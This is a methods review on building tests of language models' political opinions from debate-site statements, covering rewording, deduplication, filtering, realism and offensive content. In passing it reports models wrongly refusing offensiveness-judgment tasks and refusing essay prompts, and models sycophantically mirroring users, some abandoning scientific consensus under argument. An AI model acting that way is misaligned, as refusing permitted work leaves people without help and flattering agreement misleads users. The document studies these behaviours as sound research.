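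People make mistakes too. Rescala and colleagues list "Gay Marriage Should Be Legal" as an original title and "Gay marriage and equal rights" as the proposition that replaced it. The two are almost certainly swapped, an error that is easy to miss without a second reader.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?*, also reworded topics by hand so that each had a clear position for and against, because they wanted to train a model to argue either side. They point out that some existing collections are unsuitable because many of their statements, such as "It is wrong to destroy someone else's property", have only one defensible side. Rewording could not make that statement contested without changing its meaning.

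### One title, four treatments

GPT-4 accepted the title "Nuclear weapons are a necessary evil, and disarmament will only bring worse problems." The table shows what four treatments would do to it. The last two wordings are invented.

| Treatment | Wording the model receives | Position for keeping the weapons | What the wording assumes | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | the original title | agree | the weapons are evil | dramatic |
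| Adding a question mark | the original title with "?" | yes | the weapons are evil | incredulous |
| Rewriting by hand | "Countries that have nuclear weapons should keep them." | agree | little | plain |
| Neutral rephrasing by a model | A: "Nuclear disarmament is desirable." B: "Nuclear disarmament is not desirable." | B | little | plain |

Screening fixes none of the problems with the original title. The title makes two claims, so a model that disagrees may be rejecting either of them. It also presupposes that nuclear weapons are evil, so someone who considers them a respectable deterrent might reject the title despite wanting to keep them.

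Adding a question mark to a statement makes the speaker sound disbelieving, which may invite a "no". The method works better on Kialo theses, where Ghafouri and colleagues used it, because most of those are tidy single claims. Even there, "Everyone should be vegan?" sounds more sceptical than "Should everyone be vegan?" Changing the word order avoids the problem with little extra effort.

The handwritten version is clear and calm, but it creates a new problem. A model's answer might be that France should keep its weapons and North Korea should not, and neither "agree" nor "disagree" would fit. The proposition should name the United States if the debate was only about that country.

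The neutral rephrasing reverses which stance counts as agreement. The Pro side in the original debate wanted to keep the weapons, which is now position B, so a researcher who matched Pro with position A would reverse every vote. The word "desirable" also changes the question, since a person can think disarmament is desirable in principle but disastrous in practice.

Real rephrasings change the meaning in similar ways. For *MillStone*, Gemini 2.0 Flash reworded the ProCon question "Is a vegetarian diet better for us and society?" as two opposing positions, that such a diet "is beneficial" and that it "is not beneficial". Someone who thinks a vegetarian diet is good for people, but no better than one with a little fish, would answer no to the original question but choose "is beneficial" from the two positions.

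Rewording a statement weakens the link between it and its votes, because members voted on the original. Researchers can reduce this problem by storing the original title next to the new one, recording which position on the new statement matches Pro on the original, and having a second person check a sample. To report what share of people agree with the new wording, they need new votes.

Some evidence suggests that small changes to the wording around a title do no harm. Lee and colleagues replaced the opening "I agree with the following" with three alternatives, such as "I support the following statement". They measured how often their model placed a belief closer to another belief held by the same people than to one those people didn't hold. It did so about 67% of the time with every opening. They didn't change the titles themselves, so this result doesn't establish that rewriting titles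 is harmless.

### Duplicates and near-copies

Removing exact duplicates is easy, but it leaves statements that differ only in wording, such as the two gay marriage titles above. Lee and colleagues found 5,000 different belief statements about God and 1,470 about gay marriage. At two statements per title, that is roughly 2,500 titles about God and 735 about gay marriage.

Near-copies of a statement give its subject more weight than the researcher intended. Suppose a test set has 100 statements, of which 30 are versions of "Gay marriage should be legal" and the other 70 cover different subjects. A model that takes the liberal side on all 30 versions and on half of the other statements scores 65% liberal overall. If the researcher keeps only one of the 30 versions, the score falls to 51%, and the apparent lean almost disappears. The 30 versions also make the result look more precise than it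 is, because a model that takes the liberal side on one will probably do so on the rest.

Researchers can find near-copies by hand or by computer. Li and colleagues started with about 1,200 topics and removed similar ones by hand until 710 were left. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* describes an automatic method that converts each statement into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compares the lists on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers removed a member's earlier statements if they scored above 0.8 against a test item, so that they would not give away the answer. They chose 0.8 over the software's default of 0.75 to avoid losing statements that look alike but mean different things.

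Even at a similarity threshold of 0.8, an automatic comparison may treat "Abortion should be legal" and "Abortion should be illegal" as copies because they share nearly all their words. If the researcher merges their votes without reversing one set, a lopsided issue can look evenly split. A person should read each group of matches before merging anything.

Instead of deleting near-copies, a researcher can group all the versions of a claim, average the model's answers within each group, and count each group once. This keeps repeated claims from getting extra weight, and the researcher can also check whether the model's stance changes with the wording.

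### Language models as filters

A language model used to select statements for a test may be biased against opinions it would rate as unreasonable. Lee and colleagues' question left plenty of room for this, since "human belief" has no sharp boundary, but the 50 titles in their sample show little sign of it. GPT-4 accepted "Terrorism Can Be Justified" and "The Qur'an is not the truth, Jesus is God", and most of the titles it rejected were bare topics, contests or jokes. The main fault in the sample is inconsistency, though 50 titles are too few to rule out a modest bias against some views.

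The risk is greater if the researcher asks a model whether a statement is "reasonable", "appropriate" or "worth debating". A model trained to avoid extreme content may reject claims that many people believe. The researcher would then test models only on opinions that another model considered acceptable.

Even a small bias in the filter can look like a bias in the model under test. Suppose a pool has 500 left-wing and 500 right-wing claims, and the filter removes 5% of the first group and 20% of the second. That leaves 475 left-wing and 400 right-wing claims. A model that agreed with everything would give left-wing answers 54% of the time, although it has no political lean.

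Gemini 2.0 Flash reworded the questions for *MillStone* and was also one of the models tested, so its own phrasing may have been easier for it to interpret than for the other models. There is no evidence that this affected the results, but researchers can avoid the possibility by rewording the questions with a model they aren't testing.

A majority vote of several classifiers is more accurate than a single classifier if they make different mistakes. If each of three models misjudged 12% of titles independently, the majority would be wrong only about 4% of the time. But models from different developers are trained on much of the same text, and their errors overlap. If all three wrongly reject a claim because it sounds offensive, the majority vote will reject it too.

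People should therefore check the titles on which the classifiers disagree, as well as a random sample of those that every classifier accepted and those that every classifier rejected. A sample of 400 would be enough to measure agreement to within about three percentage points, and checking it would take perhaps a day. The readers should have different political views. The three researchers who checked GPT-4's decisions agreed closely with one another, but colleagues on one project may make the same mistakes.

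A researcher can also test a filter for political bias by giving it pairs of opposite claims in the same form, such as "Taxes on the rich should rise" and "Taxes on the rich should fall". The two claims are equally easy to agree or disagree with, so a fair filter should accept both. If the filter regularly keeps claims from one political side and drops their opposites, the researcher can change its instructions before screening the full set.

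## Whether debate-site statements are realistic tests

Researchers often prefer debate-site statements to questionnaires because the statements seem closer to how people talk. *Realism* is how closely a test item resembles what people say to each other or to a model outside the test. An item can resemble what people say to each other without resembling what they say to a model. For example, one parent might well tell another that preschool is a waste of time, but few people would type that sentence into a chatbot to see whether it agreed.

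The argument that debate-site statements are realistic tests depends on three premises: real people wrote the statements, people say similar things to AI assistants, and models answer the statements differently from questionnaire items. If models answered both the same way, researchers would have little reason to clean thousands of debate titles instead of using the 62 propositions of the Political Compass. Real people wrote most of the raw text, but only a small minority of conversations with assistants resemble it. The studies that used both debate statements and questionnaire items didn't isolate the effect of the statements.

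### What people write on debate sites

Debate.org members often wrote roughly, as people do when they argue. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues reproduce a debate titled "Will the United Nations ever keep peace?" One debater opens by telling the other to "please explain why you think the UN is doing good", and later says there have only ever been 40 days of peace. The opponent accepts the figure and replies that 40 days are better than none. Questionnaires don't contain exchanges like this, but a researcher who takes only the debate's title gets a question that could have come from a survey.

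Kialo's moderated text is much tidier. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) call it "overly concise and detached from natural discourse". The 762 Kialo arguments they collected average 14 words each. One, on whether Marvel's comic-book universe is better than DC's, reads "DC has better characters." Kialo's rules push users towards one style, and Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that these users are unusually critical thinkers. Reddit comments vary widely in style, but sarcasm and ambiguity can make it hard to tell which claim a comment supports.

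Nie and colleagues tried to combine the two sites. For each of 100 topics, they gathered up to 2,000 comments from 20 Reddit threads, matched comments to each Kialo argument, and had GPT-4o expand the argument in the style of the comments. The four-word argument about DC became a paragraph about Batman, Superman and Wonder Woman. Annotators rated 100 of the expansions on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was 4.9 for faithfulness to the original argument and 4.4 for naturalness, but only 3.3 for the relevance of the matched comment to the topic. The annotators marked the DC paragraph down slightly because it still sounded like a model had written it.

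These expansions read more like ordinary conversation than Kialo's claims, but no person wrote them. They may also be less varied than human writing. Ghafouri and colleagues found that in almost every subject, Kialo users' arguments differed more from one another than ChatGPT's did.

The more researchers clean or reword the statements, the less accurate it is to say that real people wrote them. But an original title can be hard to score, for example if it is misspelt and makes two claims at once.

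### What people say to assistants

A bare claim such as "The death penalty is justified" resembles very few of the political messages people send to assistants. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 4.30 million conversations with AI models from 2023 to 2025. Political content appeared in 3.9% of them, under a broad definition that includes asking how a state benefit works or drafting a complaint to an agency. Users mostly asked for information, drafts or help with documents, and only a small minority of the political exchanges contained an explicit opinion.

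Even a small share of messages can be a large number. Zu cites OpenAI's report that ChatGPT was handling about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. If one in a thousand stated a political opinion, there would be 18 million such messages a week. The conversations in the study are also not a representative sample, because they come from people who agreed to have their chats collected, compared models on a public website, or shared a link to a conversation.

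How often people state opinions also depends on events. After the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, political messages from users in the United States became more likely to take a stance, more emotional and more ideologically extreme. Zu found no comparable change among users in other countries. Debate-site statements may therefore be a more realistic test of how a model behaves in the week after an election than of how it behaves in an ordinary week.

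Debate-site statements are more realistic tests for models used in public threads than for those used in private chats. On the social network X, users call on the chatbot Grok to check claims and settle arguments. Elbouanani and colleagues cite an analysis of 41,735 such interactions by Mei and colleagues, who found that Grok mostly supplied information but, unlike in private use, also served as an arbiter, an advocate or an adversary. A company that puts a model into such threads has good reason to test it on the claims people argue about there.

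#### Requests from chat logs

Researchers can avoid much of the guesswork by starting from real requests. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) began with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of chats. After removing non-English and clearly irrelevant messages, they used GPT-4 to find 32,100 about political issues. About 8,700 of those asked for help with writing. Annotators turned these requests into templates by removing the issue and any wording that favoured a side, and kept everything else, including spelling mistakes. For example, "write me a positive poeem about trump getting indicted" became a request for a "poeem" about any issue the researchers inserted.

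The team also grouped the political messages by subject and extracted 212 issues. They worded each issue in a neutral, a positive and a negative version and combined these with 3,916 templates to make about 2.49 million prompts. Eight models from 2024 answered a subset. Even with neutral wording, each model took the same stance, sometimes a neutral one, in at least half of its responses on 156 to 180 of the issues. GPT-4o-mini was consistently neutral on 69 issues, including the ethics of abortion, and consistently leaned one way on 111. Those 111 include domestic violence, which nearly everyone condemns, but also gender-inclusive language, on which Americans disagree.

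Most of these users named a subject without making a claim. The issues have names such as "the regulation of cryptocurrency", so a model can show a lean without being given a statement to accept or reject. This is a realistic way to find out what a model tells its users, but it doesn't show which side most people take. To compare the models with voters, Röttger and colleagues needed outside data. They used data from ISideWith, but could match only 20 of the 212 issues. On 17 of those 20, the models were closer to the site's Democratic voters than to its Republican ones.

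Chat logs and debate sites therefore each provide something the other lacks. A researcher could insert contested claims from a debate site into templates from chat logs, for example by asking a model for a short speech on whether gay marriage should be legal. The request would then resemble what users send, and the claim would have votes from the debate site.

#### Reddit threads and Wikipedia controversies

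Some Reddit threads begin with a question that the poster wants answered, so they resemble requests to an assistant more closely than debate titles do. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, collected about 1,200 threads on subjective questions. They split people's comments into single opinions and checked how many of these a model's free-text answer covered. The models covered a narrower range of opinions when the prompt revealed the user's beliefs. A reviewer objected that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to Reddit.

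Wikipedia covers far more controversies than debate sites do, but many are obscure. For *VAL-Bench*, Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) took Wikipedia sections with headings such as "Criticism" and "Scandals" and had the language model Gemma 3 write two opposing prompts about each, which produced 114,745 pairs. A model also rated how widely society knows and cares about each issue, and about half of the issues scored 3 or lower out of 5. A tax exemption for the Indian Formula One Grand Prix scored 3, and sweatshops in Bangladesh scored 4.

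In each prompt, the model is told to explain why it believes one side. A student writing an essay might well send something similar. But a model that defends sweatshops after one prompt and condemns them after the other may just be following instructions. On a consistency scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o scored about 25 and Claude 3.5 Haiku about 69, partly because Claude refused more often. Gupta and colleagues treat consistency as a sign of stable values, but an assistant that helps with both sides of an essay question could be useful and still score badly.

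| Source | What people originally wrote | What the model receives | Human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate.org | claims, questions and arguments for other members | a title or the debaters' messages | on debaters, and often on the claim |
| Kialo | short, moderated claims | a thesis, often as a question | ratings of impact |
| Chat logs (*IssueBench*) | requests to assistants | a user's request with a standard issue inserted | none |
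| Reddit (Mundada and colleagues) | posts and comments for other users | a question to answer freely | points on comments |
| Wikipedia (*VAL-Bench*) | encyclopaedia sections on controversies | opposing prompts written by a model | none |
| Political Compass | propositions by the test's makers | a proposition, usually with four options | none |

Among the sources in the table, debate sites are the best for finding claims that people have voted on, while chat logs best show what people ask of assistants. People do say things like "Abortion should be illegal" to each other, so a debate title may be realistic enough for a study of models in public arguments. A study of everyday use should put the title into a request that a user might realistically make.

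### Kialo theses and the Political Compass

In May 2023, Ghafouri and colleagues tested the same seven systems on about 2,800 Kialo theses and the 62 propositions of the Political Compass. Six were OpenAI models, up to gpt-3.5-turbo, and the seventh was Bing AI, Microsoft's search assistant. All are now mainly of historical interest, but the study recorded a change that later researchers have had to deal with.

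The Political Compass prompts included an instruction to choose one of four options. In an earlier study from December 2022, ChatGPT gave David Rozado only 4 moderated answers out of 62. By May 2023, newer OpenAI models directly agreed or disagreed with only a small proportion of the propositions. Some of the oldest models gave no usable answers. Only text-davinci-003 was much more direct than its place in the sequence would suggest.

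This made the questionnaire hard to score, so Ghafouri and colleagues replaced moderated and empty answers with those of an older model, text-davinci-001, to place the models on the test's two scales. The position they plot for gpt-3.5-turbo therefore partly reflects the older model's answers.

The Kialo theses had no answer options, so the models could respond in any form. Newer models gave a smaller share of plain yes or no answers than older ones, again with the exception of text-davinci-003. Bing AI gave slightly more plain answers than gpt-3.5-turbo. Both sets of statements therefore show the same trend towards moderated answers.

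The study's comparison is weak evidence either way on whether Kialo theses bring out different behaviour from Political Compass propositions, because it presented the theses as open questions and the propositions with four options. It would have needed to use the same format for both to isolate the effect of the statements.

The free-text answers revealed one-sided arguments that a forced choice would have hidden. When asked whether free trade is preferable to tariffs for the United States, gpt-3.5-turbo said it had no personal opinions and then gave arguments only for free trade. Ghafouri and colleagues extracted the arguments from such answers and had gpt-3.5-turbo label the political leaning of each. The table shows the results for social and political theses.

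| Leaning of the thesis | Theses | Libertarian arguments | Authoritarian arguments | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | 143 | 202 | 17 | 474 |
| Authoritarian | 116 | 144 | 41 | 335 |
| Unclear | 719 | 432 | 38 | 2,512 |

Libertarian arguments outnumbered authoritarian ones by about eight to one overall, and by more than three to one even when the thesis itself was authoritarian. Arguments on economic theses were much more evenly split, with 93 left-wing and 64 right-wing. But nearly 80% of the social arguments had no clear leaning, and the table leaves out the arguments Kialo's users gave on the same theses, so it is unclear whether eight to one is unusual. The economic result also depends on few right-leaning statements, only 16 of the 199 economic theses.

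Ghafouri and colleagues then asked gpt-3.5-turbo for pros and cons of each thesis. It gave almost equal numbers of each, but it used distancing phrases such as "some people believe" for 4% of authoritarian arguments and 0.4% of libertarian ones. The difference is small in absolute terms, and a user who read a single answer would probably not notice it.

### Debate.org arguments and the Political Compass

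Elbouanani and colleagues measured how readily models accept arguments from people with different politics. They rebuilt 5,376 Debate.org debates on politics and economics as conversations, and ran another 148,800 conversations in which simulated users argued about the Political Compass propositions. They tested three versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Meta's Llama 3 70B.

In the rebuilt debates, the model first gave its own view of the claim, then received one debater's messages in order and replied in place of the original opponent. The first message always quoted the debater exactly. The team edited later messages only as needed to address the model, and human checkers judged that 93 of 100 edited messages preserved the original argument. Other models then labelled each reply as challenging, qualifying, accepting or amplifying the argument. Elbouanani and colleagues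 count the last two as adoption.

The simulated conversations came in two main forms. In "persona mode", each user had a political orientation and took whichever side of the proposition fitted it, so a left-wing user often defended a position the model already held. In "argument mode", the researchers assigned the side, so users of every orientation defended both sides of each proposition. For example, a left-wing user might argue against higher taxes because they would hurt workers, and a right-wing user because they would be government overreach.

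The models were more receptive to left-wing users in every setting. The table gives the difference in adoption rate, adjusted for other features of the conversation, such as how far apart the model and user were at the start.

| Setting | Left minus right (percentage points) | 95% interval | Left minus radical right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate.org, real messages | 7.6 | 6.1 to 9.2 | 12.6 |
| Political Compass, persona mode | 36.5 | 33.0 to 40.0 | 54.2 |
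| Political Compass, argument mode | 13.6 | 11.6 to 15.7 | 27.5 |

The left-right difference has the same direction across the settings, but its size varies. Elbouanani and colleagues compared adoption across 26 types of user, defined by politics, apparent expertise and style of argument. They found a correlation of 0.94 between Debate.org and the controlled experiments, so largely the same types of user did well in both. However, a correlation does not reflect scale, and the left-right difference was almost five times as large in persona mode as on Debate.org. A researcher with only the persona results would have greatly overestimated left-wing debaters' advantage on the real site.

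Much of the gap between settings probably comes from the users rather than the statements. The simulated users were told to keep pressing the model for five turns, while the debaters had been writing to another person and often changed the subject. Only 362 of the 7,075 rebuilt conversations had five turns. Persona mode also mixed politics with position, and separating them in argument mode cut the difference from 36.5 points to 13.6.

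A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Elbouanani and colleagues repeated argument mode with 50 contemporary policy propositions and one of the Qwen models. Adoption was 35.0% for left-wing users and 19.2% for right-wing users, an unadjusted difference of about 16 points. That is much closer to the Political Compass result in the same mode than to the Debate.org result. Changing the propositions seems to have mattered less than changing how the users behaved, although a single model is limited evidence.

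The position that a user defended mattered more than the user's politics. In argument mode, adoption was 29.4 points higher for progressive positions than for conservative ones, about twice the difference between left-wing and right-wing users. The gap between positions is closer to what most studies of expressed opinion are meant to measure. To calculate a comparable figure for Debate.org, someone would have to label which side of each debate was progressive.

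In another test, the models read both debaters' messages in their original order. Their preference for left-wing users did not weaken, as it should have if they simply went along with whoever was speaking. The models preferred left-wing participants in 61% of eligible comparisons and right-wing ones in 33%. They preferred the debater who had won the original vote only 57% of the time, so a model's preference is a poor predictor of how Debate.org's members voted.

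The real debates also have biases. About 42% of the users were left-wing and 28.5% right-wing, but only 2.7% were radically right-wing. Users also chose their own topics and sides, so left-wing users may have argued about subjects on which the models were easier to persuade. The regression adjusts for some of these differences. The controlled experiments complement it by showing how the models respond to the same argument from people with different politics, which the regression can't do.

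### Asking a model and arguing with it

A model's answer can depend as much on the form of the conversation as on the statement. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues introduce llm-bias-bench, which tests a model on the same 38 topics in two ways. Over five turns, a simulated user either asks for the model's opinion with growing insistence or argues for one side without ever asking for it. The researchers wrote the topics in Brazilian Portuguese rather than taking them from a debate site.

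Nogueira and colleagues tested each topic with a user who supported the claim, one who opposed it and one who was undecided. A topic counts as mirrored if the model ends up agreeing with the supporter and disagreeing with the opponent. Across 13 models, the median share of mirrored topics was 50.0% when users asked questions and 78.9% when they argued. The researchers describe this as a two- to threefold increase, but the ratio of the medians is about 1.6.

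Models differed widely in how often they mirrored the user. Llama 4 Maverick did so on 34% of topics when asked and 95% when users argued with it. Kimi K2's rate fell from 32% to 24%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 8% in both conditions. Some models gave up positions on vaccines, climate change and evolution when a user argued against the scientific consensus.

The asking and arguing conditions differ less than their names suggest. Supporters and opponents stated their side at the start in both, and those who asked for the model's opinion also argued for their own. In a sample that the researchers judged turn by turn, the model took the user's side at the first turn in 22% of asking conversations and 41% of arguing ones. By the fifth turn, the figures were 71% and 78%. These figures aren't comparable with the share of mirrored topics, because some of the models would have agreed with the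 user anyway. But they suggest that persistent questioning eventually has much of the same effect as argument.

Answers to questionnaire items are similarly sensitive, and a debate can change some models' answers far more than rewording the items does. Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2025), in *Bias in the Mirror*, asked models to rate Political Compass propositions from −10 to 10, then had them read a short debate between two copies of the same model and rate the propositions again. GPT-4's ratings moved by an average of 2.5 points after the debate and a small Llama model's by 8.8, compared with 1.1 and 0.3 when the propositions were reworded. Qwen2 72B's ratings hardly moved in either case.

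A researcher who takes a debate-site title and asks the model to choose from four options has changed the source of the statement but kept the forced choice, which is the least realistic part of the questionnaire. This weakens the case for using the titles alone as test items. Debate sites have a clearer advantage when researchers use the arguments too. Debate.org supplied thousands of arguments that people had written for each other, while the Political Compass has none, so Elbouanani and colleagues needed a language model to write arguments for its statements.

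Nogueira and colleagues believe that people who care about a topic are more likely to argue their case than to ask a neutral question. Zu's data suggest that most political conversations do neither. A thorough test would probably include practical requests, direct questions and arguments.

A researcher could isolate the effect of the statements by pairing Debate.org titles with Political Compass propositions on the same subjects, then giving every statement to the same models in the same set of prompt formats. If a model takes the same side on both statements in a pair whenever the format is the same, the source of the statement makes little difference. If its side still changes with the source, the researcher should check whether the two statements make the same claim before attributing the change to realism.

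### Old debates and American subjects

The main Debate.org corpora cover debates from 2007 to about 2018, and some of the claims have changed their meaning since. In 2010, agreeing that "Gay marriage should be legal" meant supporting a change to the law in most US states. Gay marriage has been legal in all of them since 2015, so agreeing today may mean supporting the law as it stands. The members' votes are as old as the claims, so comparing them with a model's answers today mixes differences of opinion with differences in date.

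Old claims can also turn into questions about history. A model asked whether Barack Obama deserves a second term has been trained on text about how the election ended and what came after. Researchers can catch most such cases by looking for named politicians, pending laws and predictions. Topics missing from the archive are harder to fix. In recent chat logs, Röttger and colleagues found issues such as AI regulation and the effects of AI on society, which Debate.org members had much less reason to argue about in 2012.

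A statement's age may matter less for finding which way a model leans than for measuring its opinion on a particular subject. Elbouanani and colleagues found a similar left-right pattern on the Political Compass, on old Debate.org debates and on the 50 contemporary propositions. But they didn't compare older and newer Debate.org claims. Anyone with the corpus could split the claims by year and check whether the models' answers change. Kialo is still running, so it can also supply newer claims on the same subjects.

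The focus on the United States is a separate problem that newer American debates would not solve. The topics in llm-bias-bench include printed ballots, amnesty for Jair Bolsonaro and whether Brazil should specialise in agriculture. Few Debate.org members would have had reason to raise these topics, so even a good translation of an American test would miss them.

An American set may also miss the issues on which models differ most. The models in *IssueBench* behaved alike on almost every issue, and the two largest disagreements concerned Chinese politics. Qwen2.5 72B often wrote positively about China's political system and was often neutral on China's internet restrictions, while the other models tended to be negative about them. A set dominated by abortion, guns and religion would probably have made Qwen look much like its American competitors.

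Switching to chat logs doesn't remove this limit, since *IssueBench* uses only English prompts. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends naming the population behind a dataset, because a benchmark can measure coverage only of the viewpoints its collection method reaches. For Debate.org, that population is mostly American members of an English-language debating site before 2019. Results from Debate.org are realistic for arguments among people similar to those members, but much less so for users in Brazil or India.

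### Pages that models may have seen in training

The training data of language models probably includes many debate-site pages. Developers train models on large crawls of the web, Debate.org was public for almost 15 years, and researchers have distributed copies of its debates. Neither Ghafouri and colleagues nor Elbouanani and colleagues tested whether their debate-site statements appeared in the training data of the models they studied, so the extent of any overlap is unknown.

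The alternatives have the same problem of overlap with training data. Wikipedia is a standard source of training text. The Political Compass has been online since 2001, and many papers reprint its propositions, some with models' answers. The chat logs behind *IssueBench* are public too. Overlap is therefore a poor reason to choose a questionnaire over a debate site, and obscure Debate.org titles may appear in training data less often than the Political Compass's 62 propositions.

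Overlap also damages a test of opinions less obviously than a test of knowledge. A model that has memorised exam answers gets a higher score than it deserves, but an opinion test has no correct answers to memorise, and a debate page usually argues for both sides. A model might still recognise a title as a debate topic and list pros and cons, although it would take a side if a user raised the subject in passing. Developers may also have trained their models to give balanced answers to well-known test items. Either would make a model look more neutral than it is in ordinary use.

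Training on political text can change how a model behaves. Elbouanani and colleagues trained copies of one Qwen model on 52,304 political articles, either from Wikipedia or from Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopaedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. After the Wikipedia training, the model adopted arguments from left-wing users 13.1 points more often than arguments from right-wing users. After the Grokipedia training, the difference was −1.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In each case, the articles came from a single source and were added at the end of training. A few thousand debate pages with arguments on both sides, mixed into trillions of words, would probably have a much smaller effect.

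The risk from remembered debates is greater when a study has right answers, as when Rescala and colleagues asked models to predict how people had voted. If a model remembered a debate's result, its score would overstate how well it understood the voters. In the debates that Elbouanani and colleagues rebuilt, the models' preference matched the human winner only 57% of the time, so there is little sign that remembered results shaped their replies. But nobody had asked the models to name the winner, and they might do better if asked.

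Researchers can check whether a model's training data included a debate by giving the model the opening lines and seeing whether it continues with the original text. They can compare its answers to the original titles with its answers to careful rewordings, which are less likely to trigger a memorised response. They can also add new claims on the same subjects, written after the model's training data ends. If the model is noticeably more neutral on the original titles than on the new claims, familiarity with those titles is a likely reason, and the new claims are the better guide to what users will see.

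## Whether to keep sensitive and offensive statements

After filtering statements by votes and cleaning them, a researcher still has to decide what to do with the sensitive ones. An insult can pass a balance filter if enough members agree with it, and a model may refuse to respond to even a carefully worded claim about abortion. The researcher could keep all such statements, because people do argue about these subjects in these words, or remove them all. The choice affects which opinions the test measures, and it affects the people who have to read the dataset.

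### Three kinds of sensitive content

Charged subjects, offensive wording and personal data cause different problems. The examples below are invented.

| Kind | Example | Main problem | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged subject | "Assisted suicide should be legal." | some models won't take a side | keep it and record refusals |
| Offensive wording | "Only an idiot would own a gun." | the insult may affect votes and answers | label it, or add a polite version |
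| Personal data | "Mr Hale, who teaches maths at my school in Dayton, should be fired." | publication could harm a real person | delete it |

Naming someone doesn't always expose personal data. "Barack Obama was a good president" is about a public figure, and millions of people have a view on it. Almost nobody outside the school has a view on Mr Hale, so deleting that claim costs a test of public opinion next to nothing. (The records of the people who voted are a separate privacy problem.)

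The hardest cases are polite statements that demean a group, such as "Women make worse leaders than men." This statement has no rude word to replace, and any rewording that stopped offending people would change the claim. Many readers would find it more offensive than the statement about guns, but a filter for insults would let it through. Researchers who want a test without offensive content should decide whether such claims count as offensive before they see how the models answer.

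### Whether removal changes the result

One argument for keeping every statement is that real disputes include sensitive claims. This is a strong reason to keep sensitive subjects, because a test of American political opinion without abortion, immigration or religion would miss much of what Americans argue about.

Offensive claims aren't always contested, so controversy is a weaker reason to keep offensive wording. A balance filter will remove the insults that nearly everyone rejects, if they have enough votes. The votes on the remaining insults are hard to interpret. Someone who votes against "Only an idiot would own a gun" may support strict gun laws and object only to the word "idiot".

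A polite rewording would fix that, but it might also change the model's answer. *Framing the Narrative* measured the effect of politically loaded terms by asking each question in two versions that used different terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Seven open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, switched sides in 16.9% of the pairs on average, and three closed models in 4.2%. The open-weight models switched more often when they had to choose an option (24.0%) than when they answered freely (9.8%). The terms were loaded rather than insulting, so the effect of removing an insult could be larger or smaller. Still, the result is evidence that cleaning up the wording can change the opinions a test measures.

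Deleting offensive statements is unlikely to rid the dataset of prejudice. *Argument from Old Man's View* provides evidence that much of the prejudice in debate-site text is in ordinary sentences. The study trained a word-embedding model, which places words used in similar contexts close together, on each of three debate corpora. It then measured whether, for instance, male names were closer than female names to words about careers. In the table, 0 means no difference and higher numbers mean a stronger association in the direction described.

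| Association | Debate.org | Internet Argument Corpus | General web text | Embeddings built to reduce bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European-American names with pleasant words, African-American names with unpleasant ones | 0.41 | 0.29 | 1.44 | 0.32 |
| Male names with careers, female names with family | 1.28 | −0.34 | 1.87 | 1.75 |
| Science with male terms, arts with female terms | 1.31 | 0.63 | 1.28 | 0.74 |
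| Young people's names with pleasant words, old people's names with unpleasant ones | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 0.80 |

Debate.org showed the strongest bias of the debate corpora on most tests, though its bias was usually closer to that of embeddings built to reduce bias than to that of general web text. Deleting insults would hardly change this bias, because it comes from word associations that build up over a very large number of sentences. For example, "he" appeared in the same sentence as a mathematical term 1,662 times on Debate.org, and "she" only 178 times.

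The scores are rough. In one test, European-American names appeared about 55 times as often as African-American ones across the corpora, and "Sarah" often meant the politician Sarah Palin. The study analysed what debaters wrote, not the titles of their debates, so it doesn't show how many of the site's claims are offensive.

### What content filters remove

Automatic filters also remove legitimate speech. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) studied a large collection of web pages used to train language models. The collection's makers had removed every page containing a word on a blocklist, which disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. Such a filter removes a page whether the writer uses the word as an insult or to describe themselves. If the list includes "gay", the filter will remove "Gay marriage should be legal" along with the abuse.

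Newer tests show how often a word list can flag text for harmless words. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, ran models' answers about people with mental health conditions through seven tools that look for biased or hateful text. One tool, a list of hateful words called HurtLex, flagged nearly every answer. The list includes "can", so it matched every refusal that began "I can't". Even without that entry, HurtLex flagged 85% to 90% of the answers that weren't refusals, on words such as "disorder" and "political". A researcher who screened debate claims with HurtLex would discard "Euthanasia can be justified", a topic in the DEBATE benchmark, because it contains "can".

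Replacing the word list with a language model doesn't guarantee a better filter. Kashif and colleagues also asked four models to judge whether each answer was biased. The smallest model flagged every answer that wasn't a refusal, while another flagged none in one of the two datasets. Some models also refuse this kind of work. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) gave models personas and several tasks. The models wrongly refused 14.7% of the time when judging whether text was offensive, but only 1.4% when judging whether one sentence followed from another. On the offensiveness task, the rate ranged from 0% to 87% across models.

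This is a good argument against letting software delete statements, but a weaker one for keeping every statement. A filter can flag a few hundred candidates out of several thousand, and people can then decide which are offensive, but this means someone has to read the abuse. If the insults target a particular group, the job may be hardest on annotators from that group, who may also be best able to recognise the insults. A team can reduce the burden by warning annotators in advance, letting them skip items and keeping each session short.

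### What moderators have already removed

Even a researcher who keeps every statement on a site gets a filtered set, because the site's moderators have already deleted some. Outsiders usually can't see the deleted statements. Polis is an exception, because its data exports include rejected statements and any votes they received before moderators removed them.

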